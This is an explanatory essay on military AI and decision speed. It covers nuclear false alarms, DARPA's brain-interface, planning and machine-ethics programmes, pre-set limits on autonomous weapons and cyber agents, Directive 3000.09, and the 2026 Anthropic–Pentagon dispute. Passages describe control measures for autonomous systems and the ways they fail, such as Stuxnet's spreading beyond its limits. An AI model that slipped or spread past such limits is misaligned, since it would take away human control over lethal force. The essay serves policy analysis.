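A mistake would do the most harm if it involved nuclear weapons. A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take 15 or less. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to detect the launch, 5 to assess it and reach the president, and 8 to pass on an order and launch American missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. The president would then have 15 minutes to decide if the missile came from Russia, and none if it came from the submarine.

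AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around radars, could leave leaders with less than ten minutes to respond. That may be too pessimistic for a country whose satellites detect the heat of a launch, since these weapons fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles. But a country that relies on ground radar would lose much of its warning time.

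The most famous false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, eventually five of them. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

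Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself. That decision belonged to others, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to causing a war. But he had a few minutes, a second source of information and a good idea of what an attack should look like. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer might trust an AI warning system too much to question a false alarm. Such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from.

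A cyber intrusion could cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose a country finds foreign hackers in the ground station that receives data from its early-warning satellites. The hackers may only be spying, but they could use the same access to cut off the data just before a missile attack. The country would have good reason to fear this, because American forces opened the Iran war by disrupting Iran's ability to see and communicate. An automated defence might then disconnect the station to contain the intruders, which would cut off the same data.

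This example is hypothetical, but it does not depend on malicious intent or on an AI having authority over nuclear weapons. The risk is greatest when conventional and nuclear forces share the same networks, because an attack on those networks meant to win a conventional battle also threatens the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Software that makes sensible tactical choices could create similar confusion. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar, described to Keating a scenario in which the United States tries to strike a target in China with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the missile fails to launch. An AI system might reassign the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast because the submarine could hit the target sooner. Chinese leaders would then have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack was nuclear.

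These minutes matter less to a country that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government with well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether a warning is real, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first strike has to decide before the missiles land. Horowitz therefore expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. In 2022 North Korea passed a law that calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, although "automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders, with no machine involved.

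### How speed could calm a crisis

The same technology could also give leaders more time. If software recognises a launch or rules out a false alarm two minutes sooner, the president in the earlier example has 17 minutes to decide instead of 15. Horowitz argues that this could reduce the pressure to strike first because of a false warning, if the government uses the extra time to think.

Fast defence can also reduce the pressure to retaliate. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its allies intercepted nearly all of them, and Israel answered with a small strike six days later. If the attack had killed hundreds of people, a limited response would have been much harder to defend politically. Interceptors that worked within minutes gave both governments days to think, although the two countries were at war 14 months later.

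Leaders also have strong reasons to keep control. AI Frontiers argues that politicians would never hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. It adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests by the Chinese military found none for making nuclear decisions. The United States and China have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

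This is convincing about nuclear launch, but a flash war would probably begin much lower down, for example when a ship's automatic defences fire. A leader who would never delegate a nuclear strike may still have delegated the shot that starts the crisis. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Keating that if AI helped the United States win quickly in a war over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. People would still make that decision, but in a situation created by fast machines.

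### No case on record

The evidence for a flash war is indirect, because nobody has observed all the steps together in a real conflict. The 2010 crash shows the mechanism in a market, the Patriot shootdowns show that automated weapons can misidentify aircraft, and wargames suggest how people or models might respond.

That is only partly reassuring, because automated forces have rarely faced each other. Keating notes that the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan was probably the first in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-assisted weapons. The fighting ended after four days without nuclear use, even though many false reports online encouraged both sides to be more aggressive.

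A few peaceful outcomes cannot rule out a large risk. If each confrontation has the same independent chance *p* of turning into a flash war, the chance of seeing none in *n* confrontations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Even if the probability of escalation in each confrontation, *p*, were 26%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through ten confrontations without escalation. Lowering that upper limit on *p* from 26% to 3% would take about 100 confrontations without escalation, and no one would want to risk that many to collect data.

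Simulation is safer. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out whether its goals or the options it is given cause escalation. Armed forces could also run their own defensive software against many possible versions of an enemy's and look for combinations in which a small incident grows, though they would still have to guess which version the enemy uses.

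## Can technology help people keep up?

Technology can help people keep up, mainly by preparing their decisions better. Sending those decisions from brain to machine faster helps very little. DARPA's response to its 2019 warning, the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3), aimed for a faster link. The programme has ended, and none of its six teams has publicly shown a headset that could run a drone swarm. Other DARPA programmes let software draft plans, or try to develop software whose judgement people would trust.

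### Why a headset

The most capable brain-machine interfaces use electrodes inside the skull. By late 2024 only about 50 people had received such an implant, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*. A paralysed patient may accept brain surgery for the chance to move a robotic arm, but a healthy soldier has little reason to. DARPA therefore wanted a device that soldiers could put on for a mission and take off afterwards.

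Wearable devices for reading or stimulating the brain already existed, but they were crude. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, cheap and portable, but the 2019 review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* notes that it is poor at showing where in the brain a signal comes from. The usual wearable methods of stimulating the brain, which apply electric currents or magnetic pulses through the skull, are also imprecise, affecting areas centimetres wide.

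DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* called for a device that could read from and write to 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue (a cube about 2.5 mm across), all within 50 milliseconds. "Reading" means detecting what neurons are doing, and "writing" means making them fire or stop. Even one cubic millimetre holds thousands of neurons, so a device meeting these targets would not read individual thoughts cell by cell.

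According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*, the funded teams had one year to show that they could read from and write to the brain through the skull, then 18 months to build devices and test them on living animals. Teams that passed both stages would then test their devices on people. Two teams reported grants of $18 million and $19.48 million.

### Six ways through the skull

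| Team | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Injected particles turn neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles turn magnetic signals into electrical ones |
| Carnegie Mellon | Light, guided by ultrasound | Overlapping electric fields |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) | Laser light that detects tiny movements of tissue | – |
| PARC | – | Ultrasound combined with a magnetic field |
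| Rice | Light scattered by brain tissue | Magnetic fields acting on genetically modified neurons |
| Teledyne | Sensors that detect neurons' magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound |

The Battelle and Rice designs required putting something into the body, though without surgery. Battelle's particles are small enough for thousands to fit across a human hair. A doctor would inject them into the bloodstream and use a magnet to pull them to the right part of the brain. When a magnetic field reaches a particle, the particle's core changes shape and squeezes its shell, which then produces an electric field.

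The particle has to be almost touching the neuron, because charged atoms in the surrounding fluid cancel the particle's electric field within about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre). Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* that one particle can produce about 5,000 volts per centimetre across the neuron's membrane. The membrane already has a field of about 140,000 volts per centimetre. One particle therefore changes it by less than 4%, so many have to act together to make the neuron fire.

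Battelle (2020) announced that it had entered N3's second phase after "precise reading and writing to neurons" in the first. Zhang and colleagues, who include two of the project's researchers, are much more reserved in the later paper. They say that experiments, including some on rodents, have shown that the particles can activate neurons, but that recording with them "remains largely theoretical". An interface that can only write to neurons could send a commander a warning but could not receive the commander's orders.

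In the first phase, Rice's team worked with brain cells in a dish, reconstructing their activity from the little light that came through a skull and stimulating them with magnetic fields. The team then won $8 million to move on to rodents, with human tests possible as early as 2022, according to Rice University's *Brain-to-brain communication demo receives DARPA funding* (2021).

In July 2022 the team reported that it had given some fruit flies' neurons a gene for a heat-sensitive channel and injected iron particles that warm up in a magnetic field. When the researchers changed the field, the flies spread their wings within about half a second. That was about 50 times faster than earlier magnetic methods of this kind but ten times slower than N3's target, although the half second includes the time the flies took to move. Jacob Robinson, who led the project, said in Rice University's *Wireless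 activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second* (2022) that matching the brain's precision would probably require a response within a few hundredths of a second.

This method would also require gene therapy to modify the soldier's neurons. DARPA called such methods "minutely invasive", but most people would consider gene therapy a more serious step than putting on a headset.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) worked on a brain interface that needed no injections. In 2019 it planned to demonstrate the interface first on a prosthetic limb, then on a drone swarm, and finally in a real cyber defence, according to APL. Five years later it published a more basic result, showing that its laser system could measure how brain tissue moves by tens of nanometres when neurons fire.

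David Blodgett, who led the work, said a wearable interface requires finding a usable signal and recording it through a person's scalp and skull. The 2024 result addressed the first requirement, but Johns Hopkins APL describes the second as still in development.

Carnegie Mellon's method of writing to the brain uses two electric currents that alternate at slightly different rates, say 2,000 and 2,010 times a second. Both are too fast for neurons to follow. Where the currents overlap, their combined strength rises and falls ten times a second, which neurons can follow. In principle, the currents would therefore stimulate a spot deep in the brain without stimulating the tissue above it.

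Pulkit Grover, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, later found that he had been wrong about why the method worked. When he and his colleagues cut certain neurons off from their network, those neurons no longer responded to the currents. The currents also activate cells near the surface, some of which then suppress their neighbours. Cummings, in *Insights on Limits of Non-Invasive Deep-Brain Stimulation*, quotes Grover as saying "the limitations are substantial".

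PARC's approach would use ultrasound to shake a small spot of tissue inside a magnetic field. Moving charges in a magnetic field creates a current, which would stimulate only that spot. Teledyne's sensors shine a laser through a vapour of atoms and look for changes caused by the brain's magnetic field, which is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. These two teams left less of a public record, but Teledyne's choice of focused ultrasound for sending signals into the brain has held up well. Tyler's (2026) review says focused ultrasound can reach deep parts of the brain with millimetre precision.

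Magnetics Magazine's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* reported that all six teams received money for the second phase. DARPA now lists N3 as complete, but the programme's page gives no results. Some of the research continues elsewhere. Rice University's *Rice labs tapped for brain research by UK funding agency* reports that in 2025 a British agency funded 18 brain-interface projects, including one from Robinson's group.

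N3 seems to have produced useful neuroscience but no usable interface. This is common for DARPA programmes and doesn't prove the goal is impossible. Suppose a team had met every target.

### A fifth of a second

If an operator takes 10 seconds to understand a situation and choose a response, then a fifth of a second to press a button, an interface that removed the hand movement would cut the total from 10.2 seconds to 10, a saving of 2%. A clearer display that cut the time spent understanding and choosing by a third would save more than 3 seconds, about 17 times as much.

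The result is similar in ship defence. A fifth of a second adds little to the 12 seconds a crew might have against a fast missile. In the slower-missile example, doubling the height of the radar mast gained 25 seconds, 125 times as much.

Saving time matters more when the decision is quick. A commander who has to approve one robot's action every 0.6 seconds would save a third of that time by not using a hand. But nobody can judge a target in the remaining 0.4 seconds, so the interface would mainly speed up routine approval.

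Mistakes could also cancel the benefit. If the device misreads one command in 100, and the operator needs 20 seconds to notice and undo the mistake, misreadings cost an average of

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 seconds

for each command, which is exactly what the interface saved. An army could require the operator to confirm each command, but that takes time too. For a shot that no one can undo, even one misreading in 100 would be far too many.

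### A wider channel

Supporters of brain-machine interfaces can reply that the limited information a keyboard and screen can carry matters more than the time it takes to move a hand. If an interface let a commander take in the state of a whole swarm at once, or direct several groups without typing, the commander might understand the situation faster. According to *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, DARPA's biological office has described its ultimate goal as "BCI-AI fusion", in which a person and an AI system share control of a task through two-way communication.

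The best evidence for this reply is older than N3 and uses ordinary EEG. A DARPA project that reported results in 2012 used a camera to watch a wide area and software to pick out possible threats. The software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. The researchers then flashed the candidate images to a person wearing an EEG cap, whose brain produced a recognisable signal about a third of a second after something important appeared. With the person added, false alarms fell to five an hour, and the system still caught 91% of the targets.

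This worked because the task was simple recognition, which a trained brain does very quickly. The signal showed only that an image had caught the viewer's attention, not whether the truck in it belonged to the enemy.

Implants have gone further. In 2018 DARPA announced that a paralysed man with electrodes in his brain had controlled three simulated aircraft at once and received signals back from them. This is the closest thing to the use that Emondi described, but it doesn't show that such control works better than a joystick, only that it is possible. In 2023 two American teams reported that implants let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. That is an enormous improvement for people who cannot speak, but a healthy officer can already talk at about 150 words a minute.

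A deeper objection is that the person may be the narrow part of the channel. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argued in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024) that people's deliberate behaviour, from typing to playing video games, carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If each of N3's 16 channels carried one bit every 50 milliseconds, a single device could transmit

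16 × 20 = 320 bits per second

That is 32 times what Zheng and Meister think a person can deliberately produce. They concluded that a telephone would serve a person about as well as a high-speed brain implant.

In the other direction, the eyes already send the brain millions of bits a second, far more than anyone can think about. Sixteen extra channels would add little, except perhaps as an alarm when an operator's eyes are busy, and a vibrating belt can provide that alarm without a brain interface.

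Zheng and Meister's estimate depends on how they count information, and a brain that grew up with a new sense might use it better than these figures suggest. But choosing from ready-made plays, like those in DARPA's swarm tests, is already a simpler way for commanders to do more with a few bits. Picking one of 32 plays would take only five bits, and the robots would work out the rest. A headset also could not have given the Patriot crews information that had never reached their battery.

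### Software that drafts the plans

Technology can also help by letting people do the hard thinking when they have time for it. In DARPA's SCEPTER programme (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency), software explores possible courses of action at machine speed, and people examine the most promising ones.

Armed forces already have detailed simulators, but these are too slow to test every possible plan. Suppose a commander has ten units and each can do one of three things. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans. If each simulation takes an hour, one computer would need almost seven years to test them all. SCEPTER's approach is to search a simplified version of the battle first. If the simplified model can test 1,000 plans a second, the search takes about a minute. The detailed simulator can then test the best 20 plans in 20 hours on one computer, or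 in one hour on 20 computers.

If the enemy also has ten units with three options each, the number of combinations rises to almost 3.5 billion, and the simplified model would need 40 days to try them all. The software therefore has to skip most combinations and estimate which ones matter, much as chess programs do, but without a complete set of rules.

A search this thorough is also likely to produce plans that rely on mistakes in the model. If the simplified battle leaves out fuel, the best plan may depend on tanks never having to refuel. The detailed simulator should catch that, but both models could share an error about something nobody has measured, such as how long a particular enemy unit will keep fighting. An officer will find it hard to tell whether a strange plan is brilliant or relies on such an error.

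There is little public evidence of how well SCEPTER's plans perform, but a related US Air Force experiment gives some idea. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in 2025 that its software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human team took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were workable.

Checking the plans can use up the time the software saved. If officers need two minutes to check each of the ten plans, they will spend 20 minutes, longer than the human team took to write three. They still gain if the best of the ten is much better than anything they would have thought of, or if they can reject most of them at a glance. But if they check only the plan at the top of the list, they are worse off because they have left the choice to the software.

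The people who design the search also influence the commander's choice. Someone has to tell the software how to weigh losing a ship against losing a day, and the commander will never see a plan that scores badly. DARPA's earlier Deep Green programme faced the same difficulty. An officer could reduce it by asking for plans that differ as much as possible, and for the best plan under a different set of priorities.

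This kind of help suits decisions that take hours or days. A ship's crew with 12 seconds to act cannot read ten plans, but the fleet's commander could use them the night before to decide where to put the radar aircraft.

### Borrowing a medic's judgement

Sometimes there is no time to choose from a list of options and no agreed right answer. For example, a bomb might wound 30 people, leaving one medic to decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics will disagree about some cases, so engineers cannot simply train software on correct answers.

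In 2022, DARPA began a programme called In the Moment to study whether software could make such choices in a way that people would trust. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024) paraphrases Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, as saying that the agency wanted trustworthy AI "particularly for making life-or-death recommendations".

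The method has four steps:

1. Researchers identify attributes that affect how people decide, such as willingness to take risks or how much weight someone gives to fairness.
2. They put trusted medics through difficult scenarios and measure these attributes from the choices the medics make.
3. They adjust the software to match a particular medic's profile, or a group's.
4. Other medics review decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them, and say whom they would trust with the next ones.

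The last step is a good test, because people often judge the same advice differently once they know that a machine produced it.

Early results suggest that the third step is feasible. In "Language Models Are Alignable Decision-Makers" (2024), Brian Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes and gave them to several open language models. Simply describing an attribute in the instructions could shift a model's choices towards it. But these were short written scenarios with set answers, very different from triaging many wounded people on a dark street.

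Agreement with a person is also hard to interpret. Suppose software makes the same choice as a respected surgeon for 190 of 200 casualties. The other ten may be the hardest cases, and 95% agreement doesn't show that the software handled them well. Still, if two respected surgeons disagree about 30 of the casualties, it may be unreasonable to expect the software to match either of them more closely.

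Medics may trust software that reflects their own values, including their prejudices, even when its decisions are wrong. An army also has to decide whose values the software should copy. A unit's medic might treat soldiers before civilians, although the law requires treating both according to need. In practice, whoever approved the software's profile would have made this choice, perhaps months earlier and far from the casualties.

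Triage is one of the better cases for delegating decisions to software, because people die while the medic hesitates. That does not mean an army should use software to copy a trusted officer's judgement about whom to attack. The officer's judgement was trustworthy partly because the officer could notice something odd and question it, as Petrov did in 1983. Software that matches the officer's past choices may not be able to do this.

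### Grading a weapon's ethics

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to find out whether it is possible to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon behaves in it. ASIMOV does not build weapons or software to control them.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), starts from the Pentagon's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors must break each principle into things a tester can observe. For a weapon looking for targets, these include how it estimates harm to civilians, whether it considers a different target, and whether it can call off an attack.

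The contractors then build simulated scenes and make them harder, for example by adding civilians, cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy pretend to surrender. The weapon's software would get a grade for each principle, on a scale modelled on the one engineers use to judge whether a new technology is ready. Testers need to see the software's intermediate reasoning as well as its final decision, which rules out many commercial products.

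DARPA set two numerical targets for the benchmark itself:

| Measure | Meaning | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations that the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct grade | 68% | 95% |

If the two measures are independent, the benchmark would assess and correctly grade about 54% of situations after the first year and 90% after the second. Even complete success would therefore leave about one situation in ten unassessed or wrongly graded.

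The second measure, repeatability, has a more basic problem. DARPA defines it by how often the benchmark gives the *correct* grade, but its worked example counts how often the grade stays the *same* when testers change something minor, such as the type of sensor. A grade can stay the same and still be wrong, just as bathroom scales can always show 5 kilograms too little. To know that a grade is correct, someone must already have decided what ethical behaviour in that scene would be, and people disagree about that.

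When DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The agency had budgeted $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. The programme has two one-year phases, so the work should be near its end, but the targets are still the only figures DARPA has publicised widely.

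Critics have objected that the seven contractors doing the measuring include the weapons makers Lockheed Martin, Saab and RTX. A philosopher whose team DARPA had rejected compared the arrangement to a headline from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, was less surprised, and told The New Republic that arms makers set the ethical terms for their weapons anyway. A published benchmark would at least let outsiders check those terms, and DARPA says it intends to make the tools open to everyone.

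Asaro's main objection is that ethics isn't quantitative. People develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making bad decisions and learning from them, whereas software can practise a game like chess billions of times. This is a good reason to doubt that a weapon with a high grade has a conscience, but a weaker reason to reject testing, because an army can test whether a missile keeps attacking after a child walks into view even if the missile has no conscience.

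Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon for the school strike in Minab, was a visiting scholar at DARPA when ASIMOV began. She defended it on similar grounds, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. A clear failure would be valuable if it stopped commanders from relying on such weapons.

The more practical danger is that people will use a grade as an excuse. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who also applied for the contract, feared that soldiers would say they had killed someone "because the computer told me to". A certificate could make that easier to say. Even an accurate certificate could be irrelevant if the weapon's information was wrong. A weapon that reasoned flawlessly from the outdated record in Minab would have attacked the school, and it would have scored full marks on a test that used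 the same record.

Each of these routes saves more time than the one before by leaving less of the decision to the person on duty. A brain-machine interface would leave every decision with the operator but save only a fraction of a second. Planning software can save hours, but the commander chooses only among the plans it offers. Delegated judgement requires no human decision at the moment of action, so people influence the action only through the values they built in beforehand.

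## What limits can be set before the fighting starts?

Commanders can decide in advance what a machine may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits still apply when an attack leaves nobody time to think. American policy requires some of these limits for autonomous weapons, but it does not cover cyber operations. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the policy. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

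A limit can be much simpler than the values DARPA tried to copy from medics. For example, designers can prevent software from aiming at a town without encoding why the town matters.

### Half an hour and twenty shots

Suppose an air base has a town to its west and empty desert to its east. Enemy attack drones usually come from the east at 50 metres per second. The base's radar detects them 6 km away, and its launcher can hit them with small interceptors once they are within 4 km. When a raid seems likely, an officer lets the software fire by itself, within these limits:

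| Limit | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The eastern quarter of the sky, 1 to 4 km from the base | Wreckage falls in the desert |
| Time | 30 minutes | The permission ends soon after the raid that justified it |
| Target | Wingspan under 4 metres, flying low, no friendly signal | Crewed aircraft are too big to qualify |
| Shots | Two per target, 20 in total | A fault can do only so much damage |
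| Return to human control | When the time or shots run out, or a crewed aircraft enters the area | Someone has to look again before the firing continues |

The officer has 40 seconds to call off the defence while the first drone flies from the edge of the radar's range to the edge of the firing area. After that, people rely mainly on the limits set before the fighting started.

Suppose friendly drones make 200 flights a day near the base, spread evenly over every direction and hour, and the software mistakes one in 100 of them for an enemy. If it could fire all day in every direction, it would shoot at two friendly drones a day. With the limits on area and time, the average number of mistakes each time an officer switches it on is

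200 × 1/4 × 1/48 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

or about one mistake in 96 activations. The software is no more accurate than before, but it has far fewer chances to be wrong. The real improvement would be smaller if friendly drones tend to fly home from the east during raids, which is quite likely if that is where the enemy is.

The limits also weaken the defence. Ten drones that each need two interceptors use up all 20 shots, and an enemy who knows this could send ten cheap decoys first. The launcher should therefore prompt an officer to authorise more shots before it runs out. Each drone takes 60 seconds to cross the firing area, so an officer who needs 10 seconds to authorise another 20 shots can do so in time. But the officer may have had nothing to do for 29 minutes when the prompt arrives, so a warning a few minutes earlier would help.

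An enemy could also send its drones to the west, where an officer has to approve every shot, which slows the defence. The base accepts that risk so that automatic fire does not bring wreckage down on the town. Its commander has good reason to keep the exact settings secret.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules for such weapons are in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from them. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take, information the Patriot officer needed when ordering the launchers to "ready" in 2003.

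The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it left the ambiguities of the 2012 version unresolved, and the Arms Control Association noted that it never defines "appropriate levels". Some flexibility is sensible, because a crew with 12 seconds to stop a missile and a planner with a week to study a building shouldn't follow the same procedure. But a weapon can hardly be found to violate an undefined standard, so much depends on the officials who apply it.

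Before developers begin formal work on an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Among other things, they check its safety, its resistance to hacking, the plans for testing it and the risk to things it is not meant to hit. A similar group must approve the weapon again before the armed forces can use it. Any later large change to its software, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review.

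Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised defences that protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people;
- supervised defences that protect unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

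The drone defence in the example falls under the second exemption, but it would still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. If the same base sent out armed drones to search for enemy launch crews, those drones would need the senior review.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. A missile is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular column of tanks, even if the missile carries out the rest of the attack itself. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the operator has then chosen only a general class of target.

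The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the revised directive set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and that experts found it helpful mainly because it made the process clearer. The directive is only a department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

### Rewriting the rules

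A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to its policy.

One purpose of the rewrite is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would protect American troops and allies if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgement. The rewrite is part of a wider push for speed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth corrected and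 reissued guidance meant to shorten the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and using weapons against drones.

Some barriers may well be unnecessary. If two reviews require the same test results, dropping one does no harm. But testing itself is needed, because limits set in advance depend on it. A commander can't choose a safe firing area for a weapon without knowing how often it misidentifies targets and how far its interceptors stray.

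Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued in July for a modest update of the directive's definitions. CSIS proposes a larger change, treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would matter for software like Maven, because the directive's rules apply to weapons and a program that ranks targets for a person to approve can easily fall outside them, even though a mistake in it can kill as many people as a mistake in a missile.

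Congress could make parts of the directive harder to remove. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes provisions in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, they would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS found that neither the bill nor the directive spells out what human judgement would involve. The incident reports might be more useful than a definition, since outsiders know little about how often these weapons go wrong.

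### Cyber weapons follow other rules

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded autonomous cyber capabilities, and the 2023 revision kept the exclusion. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in the directive.

The directive requires weapons to withstand hacking, so it covers an enemy's attempt to take over an American drone but not an American agent's attempt to take over someone else's.

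Suppose a commander plans to disable an enemy radar with an AI agent and then send in autonomous attack drones. The drones need the senior review, and their operators must know where and for how long they will attack. This directive requires neither for the agent, even if it could spread from the radar's network to the power supply of a nearby hospital. The law of war applies to both parts of the attack, and the Pentagon's lawyers would presumably look at both. But no single set of rules requires anyone to consider how the two will interact, for example what the drones should do if the agent fails and the radar stays on.

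Engineers could give a cyber agent limits like those in the drone defence: a list of networks it may enter, a maximum number of copies and a date on which it deletes itself. The date matters most for an agent on an isolated network, because its operator may be unable to recall it.

Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009 and 2010, had several limits built in. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed this. The software did physical damage only if it found the particular equipment used at the plant. Each infected USB stick was supposed to infect no more than three computers, and the software was to stop spreading in June 2012. The limits on spreading worked poorly, and Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world. It was harmless on nearly all of them because its target was so narrowly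 defined, but a tool with a looser definition could have caused a disaster.

The US president holds the authority to launch cyber operations and can delegate it. A 2012 order by President Obama required presidential approval for operations likely to have serious consequences, after a review in which other departments could object. In 2018 President Trump replaced this order with a classified memorandum that made it easier to delegate decisions to the defence secretary and, through the secretary, to the head of Cyber Command. That year Congress also passed a law allowing the president or defence secretary to authorise the military to respond in foreign networks to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

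The Pentagon has to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The operation is over by then, though lawmakers can object to the next one. Delegating authority removes some of the delays that used to slow cyber operations, so the written terms the president sets for that authority, most of which are secret, become more important.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

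A supplier can also set limits. Anthropic's contracts with the American government barred the use of its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to remove those limits, and the argument became a public fight in early 2026. The first five dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026):

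| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A judge in San Francisco rules against the government |
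| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations. The appeals court's majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail.

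The government did more than cancel a contract. Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products throughout the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

The two courts considered different laws and reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found "unlawful retaliation" against Anthropic. She struck down one designation and blocked both wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one and rejected the claim of retaliation.

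The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's order stops the government from extending the punishment. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

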